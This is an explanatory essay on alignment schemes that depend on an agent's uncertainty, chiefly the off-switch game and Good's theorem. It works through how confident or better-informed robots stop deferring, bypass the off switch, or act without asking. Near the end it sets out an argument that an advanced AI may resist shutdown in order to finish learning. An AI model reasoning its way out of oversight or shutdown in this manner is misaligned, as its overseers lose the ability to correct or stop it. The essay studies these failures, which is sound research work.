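# Alignment proposals that depend on the agent's uncertainty

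## What it means for a guarantee to depend on uncertainty

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial agents that do what the people responsible for them intend. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, from a program that books hotels to a hypothetical machine far more capable than its makers. Much work on alignment tries to give the agent the right goal. Some researchers instead assume that designers will get the goal at least partly wrong, and try to make the agent safe by relying on something it does not know.

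Four proposals illustrate the range. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that leaves its off switch alone because it is unsure whether the human wants what it is about to do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) devised the quantilizer, which picks at random among the best few per cent of actions from a trusted "base distribution" instead of picking the single best one, as an ordinary agent would (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proposes hiding from an AI system whether a task is real or a simulated test, so that a system with bad aims either reveals them in testing or behaves well in deployment. Finally, an agent that does not yet know which goals it will serve later has a reason to avoid irreversible steps, because a choice it can still reverse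 once it knows more has extra value, which economists call option value.

All of these proposals raise the worry that capable agents are good at finding things out. If a guarantee holds only while the agent is ignorant, every improvement in the agent weakens it, and it may be weakest when people need it most. Whether this happens depends on the details of the guarantee, and understanding them takes a little decision theory.

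### An agent that learns

Decision theorists describe an agent by what it values and what it believes. Its utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. Its world model is its representation of how the world works, including the people and tests in it. Its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possibilities in that model. Its prior is its belief before it takes a piece of evidence into account, and its posterior is its belief afterwards. An act's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the possible states of the world, weighted by the probability of each state. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

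The proofs are about an idealised agent that follows a rule such as maximising expected utility, and how far they apply to real systems is a separate question. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

Bayes' rule governs the step from prior to posterior. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it is

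P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

so a hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made the evidence likelier than the evidence was overall. Neth has an example with an assistant program, Rob, that is considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. It can ask her, but 2 per cent of the time her answer will misrepresent her taste, because the line is noisy or because she is fooling herself. The probability that Rob hears "yes" is then 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.884. Of that, 0.882 comes from the case in which she really would like the hotel, so a "yes" takes Rob from 90 per cent to 0.882 / 0.884, or 99.8 per cent. The same sum for a "no" takes Rob down to 15.5 per cent.

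The average of the posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the answer that leads to it, is again 90 per cent. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a Bayesian agent must expect, on average, to end up exactly as confident as it started. The agent cannot foresee which way the evidence will move its belief, but it can foresee that the belief will tend to sharpen, that is, to concentrate on fewer possibilities. A "no" would leave Rob less sure than before, but averaged over both answers its uncertainty shrinks. A sharper belief may still be further from the truth. If Alice dislikes the hotel and a garbled answer comes through as "yes", Rob becomes 99.8 per cent sure of something false.

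### Good's theorem

For an agent of the kind just described, the expected utility of making a free observation and then choosing is never lower than the expected utility of choosing at once. The difference is the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published this theorem in 1967 in response to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on a lot of evidence to one based on a little, when each may be correct relative to its evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reconstructs the proof and identifies a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson as a neglected forerunner. Frank Ramsey had also sketched a version but never published it.

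*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) describes an agent that thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so the agent stays in. Now suppose it can first find out, with no loss of value, whether it is raining. With probability 2/3 it learns that there is no rain, goes out, and expects 10. With probability 1/3 it learns that there is rain, stays in, and gets 8. Before looking, it expects 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8 = 9.33, so the information is worth 1.33 to it.

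The general proof needs only one inequality. Let g(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the observation has result k. An agent that chooses at once must settle on a single act for all results, so the best it can expect is the largest of the sums. An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, so it can expect the sum of the largest terms. And

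Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k)

because the agent that looks can always fall back on the act it would have chosen anyway. The two sides are equal only when a single act is best after every possible result. An agent that no answer could sway therefore gains nothing by asking. This is where the theorem touches AI safety: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their robot's reason for letting a human switch it off as "exactly analogous" to it.

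The theorem is about expectations, so true evidence can still mislead the agent. If the day in Pettigrew's example is windy, the agent learns that there is no rain, goes out, and gets 6 units instead of the 8 it would have got without looking. The expectations are also the agent's own, so someone who knows that the sun never shines in that town can foresee that the free look will leave the agent 2 units worse off on every dry day. The theorem still holds for the agent in that case, but it is no use to people who rely on the agent.

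Good's result also needs a number of assumptions:

- The observation costs nothing, and leaves the agent's options and utilities as they were.
- Observing does not change the thing observed. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, is certain that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.
- The agent maximises expected utility, and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Skyrms's counterexample is a prisoner who expects a captor to insert a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of what he sees. Neth's is less exotic: exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow for its own failures, and any such allowance makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation or other.
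- The evidence is true, and exactly one of the things the agent might learn is true in each state of the world.
- The state of the world does not depend on the act, and the prior is mathematically well behaved. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, collect the known failures under this head, along with Jack Hirshleifer's finding that other people's reactions to someone's getting information can leave them worse off.
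- The agent stays free to ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) contains a proof that free information can have negative value once the agent has to act on it, for a cautious agent that ranks acts by their worst expected value over a set of priors. Neth makes the same point about ordinary maximisers of expected utility.

Several of these assumptions matter little here, but the agent's freedom to ignore what it learns does matter. An agent that defers gives up that freedom, because deference means letting a human approve or stop an action and abiding by the answer. Good's theorem therefore gives an agent a reason to listen to the human, which is weaker than a reason to obey.

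### Five things that go by the name of uncertainty

In discussions of these proposals "uncertainty" can mean at least five things, and they do not respond to learning in the same way.

An agent may be uncertain about what people want. If Rob's goal is to give Alice what she would like, then her tastes are facts about the world that Rob can learn from what she says and does. An agent may also be uncertain whether its situation is real, when it faces a task that could equally be a simulation built to test it. This is also a question of fact, and any difference between the simulation and the real thing could help the agent find out which one it is in.

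Good's framework treats the agent's values as settled, so uncertainty about which goals will matter later fits it less neatly. London and Mohseni distinguish uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about one's own values. They prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for values, which says that under fairly general conditions, pausing to refine them has strictly positive expected utility. One condition is that the agent thinks reflection might reveal a difference in value it had missed. Without that doubt, the agent has no reason to pause, much as it would have no reason to ask a question if no answer could change its decision.

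The designers' ignorance is distinct from the agent's uncertainty. In MIRI's example, an agent is given the task of making money on the stock market, and its designers did not consider that it might cause a crash. The agent may foresee the crash and carry on anyway, because its utility function gives a crash no weight. Teaching the agent more about markets would not correct that omission.

An agent can choose randomly without being uncertain in the relevant sense. If it rolls a die to choose among six acts, it may know exactly what each would lead to. Learning more might change which six acts are on the list, but it would not make the roll any less random.

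### Testing a guarantee

A scheme's safety margin is the quantity that must stay above zero for its guarantee to hold. Testing the scheme means writing down this margin and working out how much of it remains as the agent becomes more certain.

Pettigrew's weather example can serve as a toy scheme. Suppose a designer relies on the agent's checking for rain before it goes out. The margin is the value of the information, since that is the agent's only reason to check. Keep sun and wind equally likely, and let the agent become more and more confident that it is not raining:

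| Probability of rain | Expected utility, choosing at once | Expected utility, checking first | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8.00 | 9.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/10 | 9.10 | 9.80 | 0.70 |
| 1/100 | 9.91 | 9.98 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

As the probability of rain falls, the margin rises to 1.56 at a probability of 2/9, where the agent values going and staying equally, and then falls to zero. At zero the agent is indifferent to checking, so the slightest reason not to check is enough to stop it from checking. In practice it would stop earlier. If checking carries a penalty of a tenth of a unit, the agent stops once the probability of rain falls below about 1.4 per cent.

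Some margins contain no term for the agent's belief, so they do not change however much the agent learns. A margin can also fall below zero, which gives the agent a positive reason to do what the designers feared.

A vanished margin can be harmless or harmful. In the harmless limit, the agent is right and needs no correction. If it really is dry, the agent that walks out without checking loses nothing, because the check would have told it nothing new. In the harmful limit, the agent is confident and wrong. If it is raining, the agent has the same belief, calculates the same margin and walks out as before, but it gets 1 where a glance would have got it 8. The agent's calculation is the same in both cases, so an argument that the limit is harmless has to come from outside that calculation.

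Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know exactly what a human wants and still need an off switch, because it might lack some fact that the human has and so choose an action that the human knows would be disastrous. An argument that a robot doesn't need an off switch therefore has to show that the robot is right about the consequences of its actions as well as about people's wishes.

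The harmful limit often starts with a misspecified prior, a starting belief that gives the truth no probability or far too little. Suppose Alice dislikes the hotel and Rob begins by giving that one chance in a million. If her answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time, each "no" is 49 times likelier if she dislikes the hotel than if she likes it. Provided the errors are independent, three refusals raise Rob's probability to only about 10 per cent, and a fourth raises it to 85. Rob can therefore recover from this prior if Alice has the chance to refuse four times. Had Rob begun at zero, no number of refusals would have changed that, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability. Part of the appeal of making an agent uncertain about people's preferences was that designers would no longer have to write those preferences down correctly. Neth replies that writing down the right prior over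 them is presumably just as hard.

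## The off-switch game: why an uncertain agent lets itself be switched off

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot pursue the goal once someone has switched it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues invented the off-switch game to look for an agent whose own goal gives it a reason to leave the switch alone. The game is small enough to solve by hand, and most later disputes about uncertainty and deference concern its assumptions.

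### The game

The off-switch game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering a single action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U, although she could not have written her preferences down for the robot in advance. The robot's only goal is to make her as well off as possible, but it has only a belief about U.

The robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

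| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would switch it off | Payoff if the human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A robot that waits gets U if she allows the action and nothing otherwise, so it expects E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. A robot that does not wait takes the better of acting, which it expects to be worth E[U], and switching off. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

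Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is the safety margin of this scheme. If Δ is positive, the robot best serves its own goal by leaving the switch alone. If Δ is negative, the robot switches itself off when it expects the action to be bad and bypasses the human when it expects the action to be good. Only bypassing the human is a safety concern, so the worked cases below all have E[U] above zero.

The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. If lightning operated the switch instead of a person, π would be a fixed number p, and waiting would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and zero. A robot that treats the human as one more random part of its environment therefore has no reason to preserve the switch. An earlier attempt at the problem by Nate Soares and colleagues produced, at best, a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching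 itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that when a person who knows U switches the robot off, this is evidence that U is negative.

### A human who never errs

Suppose first that the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Let G be the expected gain, the average of U under the robot's belief with every negative value replaced by zero. Let L be the expected loss, the average size of U under the same belief with every positive value replaced by zero. Then E[U] = G − L.

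A robot that acts at once gets the gains and the losses. A robot that waits gets only the gains, because the human stops it in every case where it would have done harm. So waiting is worth G, and

Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L)

Neither G nor L can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative. With a rational human, waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, which is the first part of Theorem 1 in the paper. The second part is that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, because G and L are then both above zero.

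If the robot expects its action to be good, Δ equals L, so its only reason to leave the switch alone is the harm it expects the human to prevent.

An example that Neth takes from Russell shows the size of the effect. Alice's assistant Rob thinks that an expensive hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18, which is 8 more than booking at once. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks, but the margin is only 0.5.

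A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision. If the human is rational, the margin is exactly zero, because the robot already knows what she will decide. If she might decide wrongly, the margin is negative, because waiting can only replace the choice the robot is certain is best with a worse one. The paper states as a corollary that, for a robot that is certain of U, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational.

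### The normal case

For a human who sometimes errs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is the robot's best guess and σ measures how unsure it is. Their Theorem 2 is that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its true worth rises. C is the event that she stops an action the robot expected to be good or allows one it expected to be bad.

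The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions, E[U f(U)] = μ E[f(U)] + σ² E[f′(U)], which holds for any smooth function f. When μ is positive, Δ equals −E[U(1 − π(U))], the negative of the expected value lost to the human's refusals. Substituting 1 − π for f gives the theorem.

The second term, |μ| × Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overrode it at random. The first term is what it gains because her overrides depend on how good the action is. The robot gains only if it is uncertain (σ² above zero) and the human is, on average, more likely to allow better actions (E[π′] above zero). If she were, on average, more likely to allow worse actions, no amount of uncertainty would make waiting worthwhile.

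A rational human is the extreme case in which π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0. The average slope is then the height of the robot's bell curve at zero, and the chance of an override is the area of the curve on the far side of zero from its mean. Write φ for the height of the standard bell curve and Φ for the area under it to the left of a point. The theorem becomes

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

In the table, the robot's best guess stays at μ = 1 while its uncertainty shrinks. The last column, which the next part derives, gives the highest rate of human error at which waiting is still worthwhile.

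| σ | Probability that the action is harmful | Δ with a rational human | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | 0.0002% |

The margin falls much faster than the uncertainty. Halving σ from 2 to 1 divides Δ by about five. Halving it again divides Δ by about twenty, and the next halving by more than two thousand. Theorem 1 holds in every row, so a robot with σ = 0.25 still strictly prefers to wait. But a penalty for waiting of just two millionths of the action's expected value would be enough to remove that preference.

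### A human who makes mistakes

Let the human's answer now be wrong with probability ε, whatever the stakes. A robot that waits gets the gains only when she correctly allows a good action, and suffers the losses when she wrongly allows a bad one, so waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. Acting is worth G − L. Subtracting one from the other, waiting is better if

L > ε(G + L)

With a positive mean, L is the margin that a rational human would give, Δ, and G is μ + Δ. Deference therefore pays only if

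ε < Δ / (μ + 2Δ)

This formula gives the last column of the table. At σ = 2, the robot defers to a human who is wrong a fifth of the time. At σ = 0.25, it defers only to a human who makes fewer than about one mistake in 560,000 decisions, and no human supervisor is that reliable.

The derivation doesn't assume a bell curve, so the formula should also apply to the hotel example. For a range of −10 to 90, μ is 40 and Δ is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5/41, or 1.2 per cent. Neth gets the same figure by calculating Rob's posteriors with Bayes' rule. For a range of −40 to 60, the threshold is 8/26, or about 31 per cent.

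The human can err by blocking a good action or by approving a bad one, and a single error rate doesn't distinguish the two. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the robot's belief is normally distributed and lets the human's reliability differ between good and bad actions. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. Their formula implies that waiting is better than acting when the losses the human prevents outweigh the gains she blocks. Her approvals of bad actions reduce the benefit of waiting but cannot make waiting worse than acting, because the robot would have taken those actions anyway.

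In the hotel example, if Alice never refuses a hotel she would like, Rob still has a reason to ask her, even if she lets through half of those she would dislike. But if she catches every bad booking and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the good ones, Rob books without asking. So a confident robot has more reason to defer to a lax supervisor than to an overcautious one, and people who design oversight would often want the reverse.

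Real people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" human, for whom

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

When β is close to zero the human is rational, and when it is very large she is about as likely to refuse an action as to allow it. At β = 0.5 she wrongly refuses an action worth 1 about 12 per cent of the time, but an action worth 3 only about once in 400 times. This helps an uncertain robot, because she errs mostly when little is at stake. A robot already sure the action is worth 1 still expects to lose 0.12 by asking her.

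The paper accepts some refusals to defer, such as when a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, the toddler could not judge a problem with the driving, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the robot applies the same calculation to everyone, so if it is confident enough, an adult supervisor is in the same position as the toddler with respect to Δ.

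### Two objections from Neth

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, which contains the hotel calculations, accepts the mathematics but disputes its premises. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, lists the premises in similar terms: the agent's uncertainty must be calibrated, its model of the human must treat her interventions as informative, and it must have no other way to get the same information. The next section discusses the third premise.

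Neth's first objection is that an agent may not want the information. The off-switch argument relies on Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent instead gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. It sometimes turns down free evidence because one of those outcomes is being misled by it. Agents that use a range of probabilities, because they know too little to settle on one, can also turn down free evidence.

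Neth grants that designers could reasonably choose not to build agents averse to risk or ambiguity, but points out that many people are averse to both and may want an assistant that chooses as they would. Good's requirement that the agent be certain it will update by Bayes' rule is harder to satisfy. Exact updating is intractable, and so is approximating it to a guaranteed accuracy. Even with unlimited computing power, an advanced agent would know that it is a physical system and that its updating might go wrong.

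It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Such self-doubt makes it rational for an agent to refuse free information in at least one situation, but that situation need not be consulting a supervisor. The objection invalidates a proof that the agent will defer, but the agent may still defer.

The second objection is stronger, because it applies even if all of Good's assumptions are true. Alice's answer may misrepresent her preferences, by accident or because she has a reason to mislead. Designers could try to build Rob to ignore these possibilities, but an agent that could not imagine people misrepresenting what they want would do much of its work badly. Neth's example is Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

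If the chance of a misleading answer is 2 per cent and Rob's belief again runs from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and deferring is worth 39.68, so Rob does not defer. If Rob could instead hear Alice's answer and still choose for itself, a "no" would cut its confidence that she would like the hotel from 90 per cent to 0.018 / 0.116, or 15.5 per cent. But Rob expects the hotel to be worth 45 to her if she likes it and −5 if she does not, so after the "no" it still expects booking to be worth about 2.8. It would therefore book the room even though it believed that she probably meant her refusal.

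Listening is therefore worth 40, the same as not listening, while obeying is worth less than either. Good's theorem covers only listening. Below the error threshold of 1.2 per cent, obeying is worth as much as listening because a "no" would change Rob's mind anyway, but above it no answer would change Rob's mind, so obeying can only lower the payoff. The same holds for any belief with a positive mean, and a robot defers exactly when it would have done what the human said even if it had been free to ignore her.

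Which of the two objections applies depends on whether Alice's answer is binding or Rob makes the final decision. If her "no" automatically stops the booking, Rob may refuse to submit the plan because her answer might be misleading. If Rob hears her answer and then decides for itself, the risk of a misleading answer gives it no reason to avoid asking, though an aversion to information might. Even if Rob does ask, her answer may not change what it does. The distinction makes no difference in the original game, because the human is never wrong and the robot therefore never wants to overrule the human's answer.

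Neth gives two reasons not to dismiss failures of deference as rare. First, one failure may be enough to matter if the action is irreversible. In another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change has the side effect of turning the sky permanently orange, and a confident agent with slight doubts about people's answers carries it out without asking. Second, people misrepresent their preferences so often that there is no good reason to think the failures are rare. The thresholds in the table support this second point, since even a moderately confident robot with σ = 0.5 defers only to a human who errs less than once in two hundred decisions.

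### Should the agent obey a mistaken human?

The natural defence of the off-switch game is that Rob is right not to defer. If Rob knows that Alice's answers are sometimes wrong, Rob would serve her worse by always obeying.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument precise. In its model, a human gives a robot an order each round. She knows her own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them. The robot infers her preferences from all her orders so far and acts on them, even if that means disobeying her latest order. The paper proves that the best such robot never does worse, in expectation, than one that obeys blindly, and that the two behave identically if and only if the human is rational. In the paper's example, a self-driving car should give control to a driver who grabs the wheel because the car is going too fast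 in snow, but not to a child who accidentally turns on manual driving.

These results assume that the robot's model of the human is correct. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with incorrect models, giving the robot ten actions to choose from in each round and varying which features of an action it believed the human might care about. A robot with superfluous features in its model was more obedient than it should have been, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that in the meantime designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

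Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks whether each one, taken individually, makes sense under any preferences in its model. If too many appear not to, the robot concludes that the model is missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this recovered much of what the robots with missing features had lost. The safeguard works only for a particular, simpler way of estimating preferences, and they had no comparable test for the theoretically optimal robot.

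Neth answers the defence by arguing that refusing to defer looks sensible from outside if Rob's prior, or starting belief, is reasonable, and dreadful if it is strange. When answers can mislead, whether the agent lets people correct it depends on this prior, so designers who hoped to avoid writing down the right goal have to write down the right prior instead. The only remaining guarantee is that the agent has an incentive to listen, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

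In the hotel example, Alice stands to lose far more than she gains if Rob books without asking. If 2 per cent of answers are misleading and Rob's belief is accurate, she does 0.32 better on average when it books without asking than when it defers to her. Suppose instead that Rob has the same belief but people like Alice have the opposite preferences, so that the hotel is really worth between −90 and 10 to her. Booking without asking then costs her 40 on average, while deferring costs her 0.32. If those are the two possibilities, designers should want Rob to book without asking only if they are more than 99.2 per cent sure that its prior is the right one.

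Rob would behave better if it shared its designers' doubt. If it gave a 1 per cent probability to having Alice's preferences backwards, its error threshold would rise from 1.2 to 2.2 per cent, and it would ask her. The defence of disobedience is therefore correct for an agent whose beliefs already include every doubt its designers ought to have. Neth objects that nobody knows how to write down such beliefs, and the game doesn't help with doubts that nobody thought to include.

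### When the robot knows things the human does not

So far the human has been the better-informed player because she knows U, but a very capable AI system may know a great deal that she does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Garber, Subramani and colleagues gave each player some private information. They found that a robot can then have a reason to avoid the switch even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

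In the paper's example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The payoff is zero if nobody runs the code, and otherwise it is as follows:

| | Old-style code | New-style code |
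|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages 2, so she agrees. Half of users have version 2.0, so the policy is worth 1 overall.

The assistant can do better by running old-style code without asking and asking only about new-style code. Old-style code is worth +3 to a user with version 1.0 and −1 to a user with version 2.0, which averages 1. When asked about new-style code, a user with version 2.0 agrees and gets 5, while a user with version 1.0 refuses. This policy is worth 7/4 on average, and Garber and colleagues prove that no policy does better. The user and the assistant are both rational, and their signals contain no noise.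 The assistant runs old-style code without asking because a user with version 1.0, who cannot see which kind of code it is, would refuse code worth +3 to her.

Under the better policy, a user who gets a question can infer that the code is new-style, because the assistant would otherwise have run it. The question carries this one bit of information only because the assistant acts without asking in other cases. If the assistant could attach a note saying which kind of code it had written, always asking would be worth 2, the maximum possible. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best policies if the AI can communicate everything it has observed. The same is true if the AI has observed nothing relevant that the human does not already know, as in the original game. If the human knows nothing relevant that the AI does not, the AI never needs to defer.

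Between these extremes, better information can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks. When she knows the full number, the best policy is to run one of the two kinds of code without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, and the assistant defers less. Perversely, giving the AI less information or letting it send a few more messages can also make it defer less. These examples use small, contrived tables and show only that such effects are possible. Garber and colleagues leave open how often anything similar would arise naturally.

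The assistant avoids oversight here only when that serves the user, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs in such a game at best approximate what a person cares about, so a policy that maximises them may not be the one she would want. This is Neth's worry about the prior in another form. A more immediate difficulty is that the human cannot easily tell the harmless case from the harmful one. An assistant might run old-style code without asking because it correctly judged the risk or because it misread its own code, and its behaviour would be the same in both cases.

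### Learning from noisy preferences

In the original game the robot starts with a belief about U, with no account of where it came from. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) supply one in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message and the other player acts on it. Here the message is a list of the human's choices between pairs of options. In their example, she chooses between amounts of butter in a risotto, preferring 6.5 units to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on. The robot fits a probability distribution over the taste curves that could have produced these choices. It then compares a new recipe with her usual one and decides whether to cook the new one, keep the usual one, or ask her.

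The human is "boundedly rational", meaning she chooses as well as her limited powers allow. In one version of the model, random noise disturbs her judgement of each option, so she chooses almost at random between similar options but reliably between very different ones. In another, she cannot tell two options apart when they are close enough, and says so. This model is more realistic than that of Wängberg and colleagues, who represent an irrational human as trying to minimise her own utility.

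In both versions, the robot never has a reason to avoid asking a rational human. If the human is only boundedly rational, a robot without uncertainty avoids asking her (in the second version, this happens when she cannot tell the two options apart), while an uncertain robot may or may not, depending on the numbers. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible human, but not sufficient.

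The formula for the noisy human shows how uncertain the robot must be before it asks. In the earlier case with μ = 1, suppose the usual recipe is known to be worth 0 and the noise on each option has a standard deviation of 0.5. This human would wrongly refuse a recipe worth 1 about 8 per cent of the time. The margin is then 0.354, 0.026, −0.065 and −0.078 for σ = 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. At σ = 1 the margin is still slightly positive because most of her mistakes are between options of nearly equal worth. It would be negative if she were wrong 8 per cent of the time regardless of the stakes. At σ = 0.5 the robot stops asking with either kind of human.

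Benavoli and colleagues also simulated robots that learn in different ways. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew a random taste curve, generated 30 noisy choices from it and computed what the robot should do. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the curve, as an ordinary neural network does, never asked the human. Robots that kept even a rough approximation of the full probability distribution sometimes did, and the amount of computation spent on the approximation made little difference. This partly answers the worry that exact updating is intractable, because a robot can get much of the benefit without it. But it does not restore a guarantee, and a robot that doubted its own approximations could still end up in the position Neth describes.

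Asking may also involve a loss, such as the human's time. A robot without uncertainty then never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot asks only if its margin exceeds the loss. In the table for the rational human, a loss of just one hundredth of the action's expected worth is enough to stop it from asking at σ = 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their off switch not to penalise a robot for sending them messages.

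The way data is collected can also make a human look irrational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person with two aims that she cannot weigh against each other. If a questionnaire makes her choose anyway, she may balance them differently each time and so contradict herself. The robot then takes her contradictions for mistakes, and a robot without uncertainty will avoid her oversight, even though the forced choice caused them. Developers commonly train language models on forced choices of this kind, asking people which of two replies is better. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable. In their model, this restores the original result that, with a rational human, no alternative is better than deferring.

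Two assumptions affect how widely the results of Benavoli and colleagues apply. First, the robot's prior is common knowledge in the game, so a robot that is certain is also correct. They concede that real applications are unlikely to meet this condition, but add that their conclusion about asking depends only on whether the robot is certain, even if it is wrong. Second, the robot's payoff is defined as the human's utility, so its only incentive to defer is uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) relaxes this second assumption. Its AI repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, with the off-switch game as a special case. The incentive to ask comes from rewards the AI has learned and doesn't require built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. This incentive need not fade as the AI learns what the human wants, though its reliability depends on those rewards.

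## What happens to deference when the agent has finished learning

The off-switch game covers a single decision, during which the robot's belief stays fixed, whereas a working assistant would go on learning. Suppose the robot from the earlier table, with a best guess of 1 and σ = 2, watches the human before it decides, and each observation measures U with an error whose standard deviation is also 2. If its best guess stays at 1, three observations bring σ down to 1, fifteen bring it to 0.5 and sixty-three to 0.25. Over those sixty-three observations, the highest human error rate at which the robot still defers falls from 22 per cent to about two in a million.

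Milli and colleagues model a robot that takes orders from a human, and define its obedience as the probability that it follows an order. They prove that if the robot's estimate of the human's preferences converges on the truth, its obedience converges on the probability that her order is the best one available. At that point the robot follows her only when she is right, which saves her everything she would have lost through her own mistakes. A more error-prone human eventually gains more from such a robot, but her orders are also noisier evidence of her preferences, so the robot takes longer to learn them.

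Losing deference is not a problem if the robot's estimate has converged on the truth. The proof assumes this convergence, which for a Bayesian robot in this model requires a prior that gives the truth some probability. Most of the dispute about deference and learning concerns what happens when that assumption fails.

### The argument from full updating

Alignment researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets its makers correct it or shut it down. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in an online encyclopedia, sets out an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that uncertainty about values will not make a sufficiently advanced agent corrigible. It goes roughly as follows:

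1. The agent defers because people know something about its goal that it does not.
2. What people know shows in their behaviour. Otherwise their reaching for the off switch would tell the agent nothing.
3. The agent can therefore learn it by observing them, and afterwards it has no reason to defer.
4. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

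In the fourth step, the robot's reason to defer fades when it merely expects to become confident, whereas in the off-switch game it had to become confident first.

In Arbital's worked example, an AI gives equal probability to three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, which conflict enough that no outcome is nearly best for all of them. The AI also believes that people know which function is right and would achieve reasonably good outcomes by its standard if left to themselves. It starts to optimise U₁ and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50 per cent each.

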